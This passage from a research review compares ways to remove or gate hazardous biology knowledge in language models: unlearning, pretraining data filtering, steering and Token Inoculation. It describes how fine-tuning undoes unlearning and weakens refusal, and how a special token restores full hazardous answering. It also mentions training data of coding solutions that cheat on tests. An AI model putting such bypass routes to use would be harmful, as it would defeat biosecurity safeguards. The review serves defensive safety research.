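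In the invented model, harmless biology sits at (0, 0, 3), so the protected direction is the biology axis. For a harmful biology prompt at (2, 2, 3), the weight change acts only on (2, 2, 0), so its effect can depend on harm and refusal but not on biology. Such a method should change how the model treats dangerous requests without removing much of what it knows.

Ronchetti's results on four small models mostly fit that expectation. The table covers the trained version of the method. The table's WMDP scores are for cybersecurity only, because Ronchetti did not try to unlearn biology.

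| Model | Hazardous requests answered (%) | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

On Qwen3.5-4B, refusals rose sharply and knowledge barely changed, although the training text contained no refusals. Ronchetti suggests that making technical answers less likely pushed the model towards refusals it already tended to produce. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before or after training. Only Granite lost much of its WMDP score, and it lost even more on MMLU. Across all the settings Ronchetti tried, every large fall in WMDP came with a fall in MMLU. A second version, which computes the weight change directly instead of training it, showed the same pattern.

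The protection can't be the only reason the knowledge survived. When Ronchetti trained the same change on Qwen3.5-4B without the projector, the WMDP score still fell by only about two points. Changing the attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers may be a poor way to change what a model knows. The study also doesn't compare the method with RMU. Its main measure of collateral damage is the share of matched benign questions that the model doesn't refuse. That share was at least 99.6 percent both before and after the change, but it doesn't show whether the answers were still correct.

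Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, try to remove individual facts without contrasting harmful with benign material. They argue that unlearning usually fails because it changes representations that many facts share. For example, the weight change for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the change for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact or by removing the concept of a capital.

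In an MLP layer, each token's contribution to a weight change is the product of two lists of numbers, the activations a entering the layer and the gradient g, which indicates how the layer's output should change to reduce the loss. CIR strips the common part from both before multiplying them. For activations, it removes the average direction and then the 24 directions along which they vary most (their principal components):

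$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}\left(a' \cdot \text{PC}_i\right)\text{PC}_i$$

Here a′ is the activation after removal of the average direction. CIR does the same for gradients with 36 components, and the weight change becomes the product of what remains. The best source for the common directions was the forget set itself. If every hazardous text produces the harm signal, the signal is common to all of them, so CIR should discard it along with general biology and keep only what is specific to one fact.

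Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped CIR when the model's loss on general text had risen by 0.1 percent. They allowed the older methods a 3 percent rise because none reduced accuracy usefully under the stricter limit. They then trained each model on related facts to see whether the lost ones came back. CIR's remaining reduction in accuracy was over 30 times that of the best older method, Circuit Breakers, which also disrupts activations on harmful text. The ratio is large partly because almost none of the older methods' reduction remained.

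In 50 unlearning runs, further training could undo only the forgetting that happened after the loss on ordinary text had risen by more than 0.1 percent. Sondej and Yang argue that when unlearning damages shared representations, training on any text that uses those representations can repair them and reverse the unlearning. If so, entanglement would make removal less durable as well as more damaging to the model's other abilities.

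CIR succeeded at a narrower task than RMU's. Li and colleagues trained RMU without the WMDP questions because they wanted it to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge from limited samples. Sondej and Yang instead generated three sentences from each question and used those as the forget set, so the model unlearned the facts they tested it on. A developer using CIR this way would need a list of the dangerous facts. The comparison with older methods also limited damage on general text, so it is weak evidence about how well CIR preserves knowledge of ordinary virology.

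### Three uses of a harm signal in removal

A harm signal might help a developer choose which knowledge to remove, find where the network stores it, or check the result of removing it, and each use needs different evidence.

In all of these studies, people judged which content to remove. Li and colleagues collected the papers behind their questions, and Sondej and Yang started from the questions themselves. SRMU's results show that a contrast between hazardous and harmless text can improve the trade-off once people have sorted the text. No experiment here used a model's own harm signal to sort it. It's unclear whether this would work, because the signal comes from requests, and a research paper on influenza transmission contains no request. He and colleagues' probes do work on longer text, but they responded partly to its subject.

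The evidence on finding where knowledge is stored is mostly negative. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones worked no better than a random vector as an unlearning target, and removing it lowered WMDP scores less than removing the truthfulness direction. Ronchetti's matched questions led to a weight change that mostly affected refusal. CIR, which located individual facts most precisely, used no harm contrast and probably discards the harm signal. These studies used different models, layers and loss functions, so comparing them doesn't rule out a method that finds knowledge with matched pairs, but none of them demonstrates one.

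The harm signal can't show whether unlearning has removed knowledge. After Ronchetti's treatment, Qwen3.5-4B answered far fewer hazardous requests but kept almost all of its WMDP score. In Llama-3-8B, a random vector removed much of the WMDP score without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Checking for unlearning therefore requires a separate test of the knowledge, followed by further training to see whether it returns.

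Measuring harmfulness and refusal is still useful for catching side effects. Dang and colleagues' treatments kept WMDP scores low, but one treated model refused every harmless request they tested and another refused almost no harmful ones. A developer who checked only the knowledge scores would have missed both problems. Matched benign questions can also reveal lost virology knowledge if someone grades the answers for correctness.

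## Teaching refusal after the knowledge was filtered out of training

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the knowledge. A developer can instead filter the relevant text out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. Users could still ask this model the influenza question, and the developer would probably prefer that it refuse rather than confidently make up an answer. It is unclear whether refusal training would work on a subject missing from the pretraining data, and some researchers argue that models refuse more precisely when they keep the hazardous knowledge.

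### Filtering medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they couldn't train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their definition of medicine included diagnosis, treatment, immunology and virology, but not public health or non-medical genetics. The dangerous influenza question and the harmless vaccine question would both count as medical.

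Most earlier filters dropped whole documents. Rathi and Radford argue that this throws away good text, because medical knowledge often sits in short passages of otherwise unrelated pages. About 77 percent of the documents in their corpus of educational web pages contained medical tokens. They built a document filter for comparison, and it flagged 18 percent of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

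To label single tokens, they picked out 600 features with medical descriptions from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels so that they could run it over the whole corpus. It disagreed with the labels on about 11 percent of tokens.

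They compared two ways of treating the flagged tokens:

- Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but drops them from the training objective. The model reads "catheter" as context for later words, but training never adjusts it to predict "catheter".
- Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read it either.

Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, but the model may still learn something about medical terms by reading them.

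Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. For each filtered model, they measured the prediction error L on medical articles and estimated how much computation C an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error. The ratio is the compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

The slowdown from filtering is how many times more computing a filtered model needs to reach the same error as an unfiltered one. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 when tokens were removed and about 30 when whole documents were filtered. Both figures grew with model size.

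The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation. In this kind of training, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so an unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would have about 22 million parameters, well below the 61 million at the bottom of the range. The conclusion that removal works far better than document filtering doesn't depend on the exact number.

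The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects. It also made free-form answers to health questions much less likely to be correct. Rathi and Radford give the factor as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. One of these models answered that bullying, peer pressure and social media can contribute to botulism.

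### What the refusal test asked of the models

To check whether the filtered models still distinguished medical text, Rathi and Radford first trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate medical tokens from all others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models. A probe can therefore detect a subject in a model's activations even when training largely left that subject out.

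After training the 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each one to refuse medical questions. They used questions from HealthSearchQA, a set of medical questions that people commonly search for, and paired each with a one-sentence refusal. They also included general instructions from Alpaca with ordinary replies. They then tested the models on new prompts from both sets, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

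The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general instructions. The masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one and didn't refuse general instructions. The model trained on filtered documents refused general instructions almost as often as health questions. Only token removal improved refusal training over no filtering. In a second version of the test, the models had to produce a special refusal marker instead of a sentence. Token removal again did best, masking matched the unfiltered model, and document filtering did slightly worse.

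The models had to tell one topic from another. Every health question counted as one to refuse, although these were ordinary consumer questions and neither set consisted of harmful requests. In the invented model, this is the contrast between refused harmless biology at (0, 2, 3) and small talk at (0, 0, 0). The harm entry is zero in both groups, so the training could not connect refusal with harm. The test also had no separate set of biology questions, so it is unknown whether refusals would have spread to that neighbouring subject, which the filter was meant to spare.

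Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. After token removal, most medical language is new to the model, so it can pass a refusal test by refusing whatever looks unlike its training data. This would also explain why removal worked better than masking, since a model trained with masking has still read medical words many times as context.

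Another probe experiment supports their explanation. They trained probes on the 61-million-parameter models to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The probes did substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered or document-filtered ones, although probes on all the models separated either subject from non-medical text about equally well. Larger models might do better, as they did at recognising medical tokens in general.

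If refusal depends on unfamiliarity, the dangerous influenza question and the vaccine question would be equally unfamiliar to the model, and it would refuse both. That is good enough for a developer who wants the model to refuse all of virology. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering doesn't allow finer control within the filtered domain and is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes the filtered models as "remaining alignable afterwards". The experiment supports this for refusing an entire subject, but it didn't include both harmful and harmless requests on the same subject.

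Refusals learned this way may also differ from safety refusals. A model that refuses because it lacks the knowledge may be acting more as it does when it declines an unanswerable question, and Joad and colleagues found that those refusals have a clearly different direction from safety refusals. Rathi and Radford didn't compute refusal directions, so this is a guess.

### Toxic text in pretraining

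Research on toxic language had given reasons to expect the opposite result. According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 study led by Shayne Longpre found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering. Li, Chen and colleagues then asked whether toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to control afterwards.

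One experiment used a tiny network whose activations had only four entries, too few to give each of its 12 features a separate direction. A feature's overlap, defined as its largest absolute cosine with any other feature, was high for features that were rare in the training data and fell towards the average of about 0.8 as they became more common. By analogy, a language model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction shared with unrelated concepts. Steering along that direction would then damage other abilities.

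For the main experiment, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice. They then fitted a linear probe to each attention head, using 8,960 short texts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups that people had rated for toxicity.

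The probes were more accurate on average in the model with 25 percent toxic text than in the one with none (p = 0.0002). The improvement was small, with a 95 percent interval of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The test also seems to compare attention heads within trained models, so it gives little information about how much the average would vary between training runs. Li, Chen and colleagues focus more on the best heads than on the average, because steering uses only those heads, and the model with toxic text had more heads with high accuracy.

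The detoxification effects are much larger. The researchers steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model wrote, and scored the output from 0 to 100 with an automated toxicity rater. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10 percent toxic text. The last column shows the prediction error on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model.

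| Toxic text in pretraining | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model that had seen toxic text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both benchmarks, with almost the same increase in prediction error. With strong steering, its error rose more than the clean model's, so comparing the two at equal strength favors the toxic-data model. It is fairer to compare its medium setting with the clean model's strong setting, because their errors are similar. In that comparison, the toxic-data model was less toxic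 on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Other training methods gave uneven results. With preference training, which teaches a model to favour better-rated answers, adding 10 percent toxic text lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5. With ordinary fine-tuning, the score fell only from 39.3 to 37.6. Beyond 10 percent, toxicity after steering rose again even though the model kept getting better at identifying toxic text, so a concept that is easier to recognise is not always easier to steer.

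Unlike these experiments, which concern the toxicity of text, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to harmful requests. The researchers scored web text for safety, then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model on all of it and another on only the safest category. Both models received the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and afterward answered almost no harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusal. After that, the model trained on all the text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and the one trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8 percent.

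Maini and colleagues attribute the difference to the second model's lack of exposure to unsafe text. That is plausible, but restricting the data also made it less varied, and the five-point gap is modest. They got a more convincing result by putting the unsafe material back in altered form. Rewriting it with explanatory context lowered compliance to 33.6 percent, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding text explaining why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent.

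### A property of text and a body of facts

Toxicity is a property of the text itself, and insulting someone takes no special knowledge. Most of the words in an insult also appear in clean text. A model trained only on clean text has therefore seen those words but few examples of their abusive use, so a new insult may not look unfamiliar to it. Medicine has its own vocabulary, so filtering it out leaves a gap that is easy to detect. Rathi and Radford use this difference to reconcile their result with the earlier findings on toxicity.

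In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between propensities and knowledge. Propensities, such as producing toxic text or trying to comply with a harmful request, don't require precise information. Scientific knowledge consists of exact facts that come from a small part of the training data. They speculate that filtering can reliably suppress knowledge but not propensities.

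The distinction fits the results, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Rathi and Radford removed text from the corpus and counted the model's refusals of questions, while Li, Chen and colleagues added text and measured the toxicity of the model's own writing.

The harmfulness of a request depends on what it asks for, which makes it more like toxicity than like a topic such as medicine. A dangerous question about influenza and a question about flu vaccines can share most of their vocabulary. Filtering out virology would leave plenty of text about violence, theft and fraud, and base models may well form much of their harm signal from that text. A filtered model might therefore still represent a plainly worded request for a more contagious flu as harmful. A request in technical language would be harder to recognize as harmful, since the danger would lie in terms the model can't interpret.

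### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. In the strictest version, they dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from the WMDP biology papers, which removed 8 to 10 percent of documents. The models' general abilities didn't noticeably decline.

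WMDP's biology questions are meant to measure hazardous knowledge, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of them right, far above guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. A score in the thirties or forties on the full benchmark may partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

The filtered models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text. O'Brien and colleagues reported that this was more than ten times the resistance of protections added after training. Further training on encyclopaedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the advantage of filtering over RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, depended on the kind of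 filter. To catch up with the unfiltered model, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens of medical text as one treated with RMU, while a model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many.

Two later papers limit what we can conclude from this resistance. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that an unfiltered model can become slower to retrain than a filtered one without any change in what it computes, so missing information may not be the only reason the Deep Ignorance models recover slowly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering was relatively easy to reverse in models of protein sequences, which may behave differently from models of ordinary text.

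The main experiments in *Deep Ignorance* measure knowledge, not harm recognition. O'Brien and colleagues didn't instruction-tune their models, so there was no refusal to study, and they left the question of what ignorance looks like inside a network to future work. *Bergson* (2026) later used one of the filtered models to trace which training tokens contribute most to biosecurity knowledge. It's unclear whether anyone has since measured the harm signal in these models.

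*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes linear probes trained on Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences rather than language, whose training data was filtered. The probes' predictions of how virulent a virus is had a correlation of up to 0.46 with the true values, which accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation. Some information about a hazard can evidently remain readable after filtering. However, virulence is a property of the virus, so a probe for it wouldn't show whether a user's request was dangerous.

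Recognizing harmful requests would matter most when the request itself supplies the missing knowledge. The filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Unfamiliarity may be a poor guide to refusal when the passage explains its own terms. Because the models are public, researchers could test this directly by instruction-tuning the filtered and unfiltered versions in the same way, teaching both to refuse harmful requests from other fields, and comparing them on matched harmful and harmless questions about biology.

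## Teaching refusal while the hazardous knowledge is kept

A developer can leave hazardous knowledge in a model and teach the model to refuse questions that call for it, instead of filtering the knowledge out. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that this makes refusal more precise, because a model that has learned the dangerous answers can base its refusal on the answer it would have given. They tested their method, Token Inoculation, on five instruction-tuned open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

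The method adapts inoculation prompting, a way to train models on flawed data. In an example from Anthropic, the data contain solutions that cheat on coding tests. The developer adds an instruction to cheat to every training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model, hoping that the model will then cheat only when asked. The wording seems to matter. In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), instructions that described the unwanted behaviour worked, but a meaningless trigger phrase did not. Token Inoculation replaces the instruction with a single new token. The token means nothing to the model at first, so Lee and colleagues had to give it a meaning.

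### Marking sentences, then teaching two replies

In the first stage, Lee and colleagues continued pretraining the model on 5,000 of the biology papers behind WMDP and 10,000 encyclopaedia articles. They placed the new token before each hazardous-looking sentence in the papers. They never trained the model to predict the token, so the model shouldn't learn to write it.

To decide which sentences looked hazardous, they used a small separate network that turns a sentence s into a list of numbers e(s). They gathered 1,000 sentences with words from laboratory manipulation, such as "plasmid" and "CRISPR", and 1,000 with words from clinical medicine, such as "patient" and "cohort". The hazard score compares a sentence with the difference between the two averages:

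$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{manipulation}} - \mu_{\text{clinical}}}{\left\|\mu_{\text{manipulation}} - \mu_{\text{clinical}}\right\|}, \qquad \text{score}(s) = \cos\big(e(s),\, v\big)$$

At a threshold of 0.15, the token preceded 40.5 percent of the sentences. The score is a difference in means, and it has that method's usual weakness of separating laboratory vocabulary from clinical vocabulary rather than dangerous sentences from safe ones. In a paper on Epstein-Barr virus, which causes glandular fever, one marked sentence only lists the immune cells that control the infection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a keyword heuristic.

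The second stage fine-tuned the model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from the same papers. In each question, the token came directly before the correct letter. The data also included copies of 500 questions without the token, each followed by a refusal. Another 7,089 examples of general chat, common-sense questions and grade-school science taught the model to keep answering other questions. The token is absent when people use the model, so it should refuse questions like the original 2,000.

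Lee and colleagues compared Token Inoculation with plain refusal training, which uses the same data without the answers under the token. Plain refusal training therefore contrasts refused questions about hazardous biology with answered questions on other subjects, much like harmful biology and small talk in the invented model. A model that refused all advanced biology would fit those examples perfectly. Token Inoculation adds advanced biology questions that the model answers only under the token. Neither data set includes an ordinary virology question answered without the token, so any selectivity in Token Inoculation has to come from what the model learns under the token.

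### Scores on hazardous and neighbouring questions

The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the main model, averaged over three runs. The MMLU column covers only biology, virology and the non-science subjects.

| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.2 | 79.7 | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 0.83 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 0.42 |
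| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.69 |

The combined score balances safety against the model's remaining knowledge of virology, the subject closest to the hazardous material. If W is the WMDP score, V the MMLU virology score and a subscript 0 marks the original model, then

$$S = 1 - \frac{W}{W_0}, \qquad U = \frac{V}{V_0}, \qquad \text{combined} = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

Token Inoculation lowered the virology score from 53.6 to 48.2, so S is 0.77, U is 0.90 and the combined score is 0.83.

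This measure favours methods that refuse. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses can score far below 25 percent on WMDP, while one that has forgotten everything and guesses will score about 25. An ideal unlearning method that left the model guessing on WMDP and did not reduce its virology accuracy would get a combined score of about 0.81, lower than Token Inoculation's. RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, had therefore removed about as much as the test could detect. The difference in virology accuracy is more informative. RMU's combined score implies that its virology accuracy fell to about 36 percent, against 48.2 for Token Inoculation.

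Plain refusal training suppressed WMDP answers best but lost much of the rest. Its results also varied widely. Its combined score for the 14-billion-parameter model was 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over three runs, and a separate breakdown in the same study gives 0.64. On Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it scored 0.76 against 0.79 for Token Inoculation, a difference well within the variation between runs.

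Token Inoculation had the highest combined score on all five models, but it didn't always preserve general knowledge as well as it did on Qwen2.5-14B, where it kept 93 percent of the MMLU score. On Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU fell from 71.9 to 56.2, and WMDP fell only to 30.2. The MMLU average can also hide losses in biology. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for chat scored 66.4 percent on MMLU's biology questions, compared with 89.6 for the original model, but 89.2 percent on non-science questions, compared with 79.4. The gain on non-science questions probably reflects practice with the thousands of multiple-choice questions in the fine-tuning data.

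To see what each stage contributed, Lee and colleagues repeated the training without marking any sentences in the first stage. The WMDP score fell only to 36.9 percent, while the virology score stayed at 50.4 percent. Much of the effect therefore came from fine-tuning with a token that had no prior meaning. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke describe how this can happen. If the same arbitrary text accompanies a behaviour throughout training, the model can learn to show the behaviour only when that text is present, which they call conditionalization.

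Lee and colleagues also translated the activations near the model's last layer into predictions of the next word. Adding the token made refusal words such as "Sorry" less likely and words such as "virus" more likely. In the model trained without marked sentences, the token still made refusal words less likely but did not make virology words more likely. Fine-tuning was therefore enough to link the token to refusal, but its link to virology came from the marked papers.

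### Wrong answers that sound actionable

Because a multiple-choice letter gives little information, Lee and colleagues also asked the questions without answer options and had a language model grade the replies. They retrained Token Inoculation and plain refusal training with written answers, but used the existing version of RMU. The table gives percentages of replies from one run of each method.

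| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: judged actionable | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7 | 0.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3 | 87.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| Plain refusal training | 2.0 | 94.7 | 3.5 | 21.7 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 8.4 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 0.0 |

RMU's model almost never refused, and 91.2 percent of its replies to hazardous questions were wrong. Three language models, including the one that had graded the replies, judged whether each reply contained procedures, quantities, materials or similar detail that could contribute to a biological hazard. Of RMU's replies, 13.8 percent were flagged by at least one of the three. Only 8.4 percent were correct, so at least 5 percent of all replies were both wrong and flagged.

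Lee and colleagues take this as a danger of unlearning, because a wrong answer may still give an attacker useful information. But the three models that judged whether replies were hazardous were not shown the correct answers. On 142 questions whose correct option at least two judges considered actionable, they flagged 88.7 percent of the original model's replies, although only 25.4 percent were correct. Evidently they flagged specific-sounding detail whether or not it was true. The 13.8 percent therefore shows that RMU's model still produced such detail, but not that the detail would help anyone.

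Plain refusal training produced fewer flagged replies than Token Inoculation, but Token Inoculation answered more virology questions correctly and refused fewer of them. It still refused 30 percent, enough for a vaccine researcher to notice.

### Where refusals fall among virology questions

To study where refusal stops, Lee and colleagues recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-14B just before its reply, at layer 45 of 48, for every WMDP biology question and all 166 virology questions. They projected these 5,120-dimensional activations onto the first two principal components, the directions along which they varied most. The first component nearly matched the difference between the mean activations for WMDP and virology questions (cosine about 0.95), so it roughly orders questions from benign to hazardous.

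In this picture, 43 percent of the virology questions lie inside the region that holds 90 percent of the WMDP questions. After plain refusal training, the model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions, and the boundary between refused and answered questions ran through the overlap between the two groups. With Token Inoculation, it refused 33 of them, and the boundary moved to the edge of the WMDP group.

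After plain refusal training, a question's position along the first component predicted refusal equally well for WMDP and virology questions, and the refusal rate reached 100 percent for both. After Token Inoculation, the model still refused 100 percent of WMDP questions at the hazardous end, but only about a third of virology questions at the same position. The model therefore had not just become less willing to refuse in general, and must have used something besides that component to tell the two groups apart.

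The overlap doesn't show that the two kinds of question are inseparable inside the model, because points that coincide in two dimensions can lie far apart in the other 5,118. It is also unclear what separates them. Lee and colleagues believe it is the answer each question calls for. But the two groups come from different benchmarks, with different authors and styles of question, and the multiple-choice prompts open by naming the subject. A model could use any of these cues, just as Wang and colleagues' probes used phrasing.

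### The randomised test of whether knowledge matters

Lee and colleagues then tested whether selectivity depends on the model's knowledge of the hazardous answers. They measured it as

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on benign questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}$$

The chat-trained version refused 25.3 percent of virology questions and 86.3 percent of WMDP questions, which gives it a selectivity of 0.71. A model that refused both equally often would have a selectivity of 0.

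The researchers started every run from the same copy of the model, taken after the first stage. They varied the share of correct answers among those taught under the token, using five levels from 30 to 100 percent, and kept the refusal examples the same. They ran each level five times and dropped one of the 25 runs because its refusal rates fell outside limits they had set. In the other 24, selectivity rose with the model's accuracy on hazardous questions under the token, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

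Because the researchers set the share of correct answers themselves, differences between the levels can support a causal claim about it. The correlation of 0.54, however, is between selectivity and the accuracy each run reached, which is itself a result of the training. A run in which the fine-tuning worked better could do well on both. The correlation with the share the researchers assigned is less open to this problem. They report one for a version with long written answers, where it is 0.52 over 15 runs (p = 0.045), compared with 0.68 for the accuracy reached. This is moderate evidence that teaching more correct answers makes refusal more selective.

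The result is weaker evidence about knowledge, because every run started from the same model, which had already scored 79.2 percent on WMDP. Answers that are right only 30 percent of the time are close to random guesses, so a model trained on them may learn to give a letter without attending to the question and still retain its knowledge of virology. Low accuracy under the token could then mean that the model had stopped showing its knowledge without losing it. Correct answers may help mainly because they reward the model for attending closely to the question.

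The model given plain refusal training also started with the full knowledge, but it refused more than half of the virology questions, so having the knowledge was not enough to make refusal selective. Lee and colleagues counted refusals and didn't measure a harm signal, so the test provides no direct evidence about recognising harm.

### Does selective refusal need the knowledge?

Lee and colleagues cite the research on toxic text as a sign that models need exposure to hazardous material to refuse precisely. Rathi and Radford seem to have found the reverse, since removing medical text from pretraining improved refusal training. The two studies differ in almost every respect.

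| | Rathi and Radford | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Medicine, as a stand-in | Hazardous biology |
| Model | 1.8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on filtered text | 1.5 to 14 billion, with the knowledge already present |
| Questions to refuse | Ordinary consumer health questions | WMDP biology questions |
| Questions to answer | General instructions | Virology, biology and non-science exam questions |
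| Main scoring | Share of written replies that a language model classed as refusals | Multiple-choice accuracy, with refusals found by key phrases |

The results don't conflict, because they concern different boundaries. Rathi and Radford's models had to tell medicine from everything else, and unfamiliar vocabulary was enough for that. Token Inoculation also managed this easily, refusing only 0.1 percent of non-science questions. Lee and colleagues tested a harder boundary within biology, between WMDP and virology, where Rathi and Radford had no refusal test. Rathi and Radford's nearest evidence is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results, since probes on the token-filtered models did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Only the broad claims that each study could be taken to support conflict. Knowledge of a subject doesn't seem necessary for refusing the whole subject,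 but whether it is necessary for refusing part of it remains open.

A model that refuses because it lacks knowledge may also learn little about danger. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals of unanswerable and unsafe questions on 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had an unanswerable question (about something fictional, for instance), an unsafe one, and an acceptable counterpart to each. In six versions of three open models, the two refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Joad and colleagues measured a much lower 0.31 between general safety and unanswerable questions, probably in part because Son and colleagues matched topic and wording.

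Probes trained to detect unsafe questions also detected unanswerable ones with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but probes trained on unanswerable questions detected unsafe ones with only 58 to 63 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. If a filtered model refuses medical questions because they look unfamiliar, its refusals may look like safety refusals but rest on a distinction that is nearly useless for telling a dangerous influenza question from a harmless one.

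Token Inoculation has not passed that test either. WMDP questions are proxies for hazardous knowledge, not requests from people who intend harm, and Lee and colleagues didn't pair them with harmless questions on the same point. Their cybersecurity experiment suggests that knowledge alone isn't enough for a model to separate harmful questions from harmless ones. They added about 3,000 harmless security questions to the fine-tuning data because benign security knowledge lies closer to the hazardous material, and the model was otherwise prone to refuse questions about it.

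### Who controls the token and the weights

A model treated with Token Inoculation keeps all its hazardous knowledge. When the developer's software supplied the token, the chat-trained Qwen2.5-14B scored 80.4 percent on WMDP biology and refused no questions. Without the token, the same weights scored 10.1 percent and refused 86.3 percent of the questions. This is unusually direct evidence that refusal can change while knowledge stays intact, but it also means the protection depends on who can supply the token.

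Lee and colleagues assume a closed service, in which the developer keeps the weights and users send only text. Users who typed the token's name into a question got more refusals, which made the model less useful. It refused 38 percent of virology questions when the software recognised the token and 78 percent when the software treated the name as ordinary text.

A related experiment suggests that behaviour tied to a token can also appear without it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, studied bad behaviour instead of hazardous knowledge. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents stating that AI systems may misbehave in a special mode named by a new token, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice under that token. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model not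 trained on the documents. Prompts that resembled the special mode raised the rate to between 38 and 51 percent. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model, and an ordinary inoculation prompt suppressed risky advice better. Lee and colleagues' serving tests covered the token itself, but not prompts that resemble its context.

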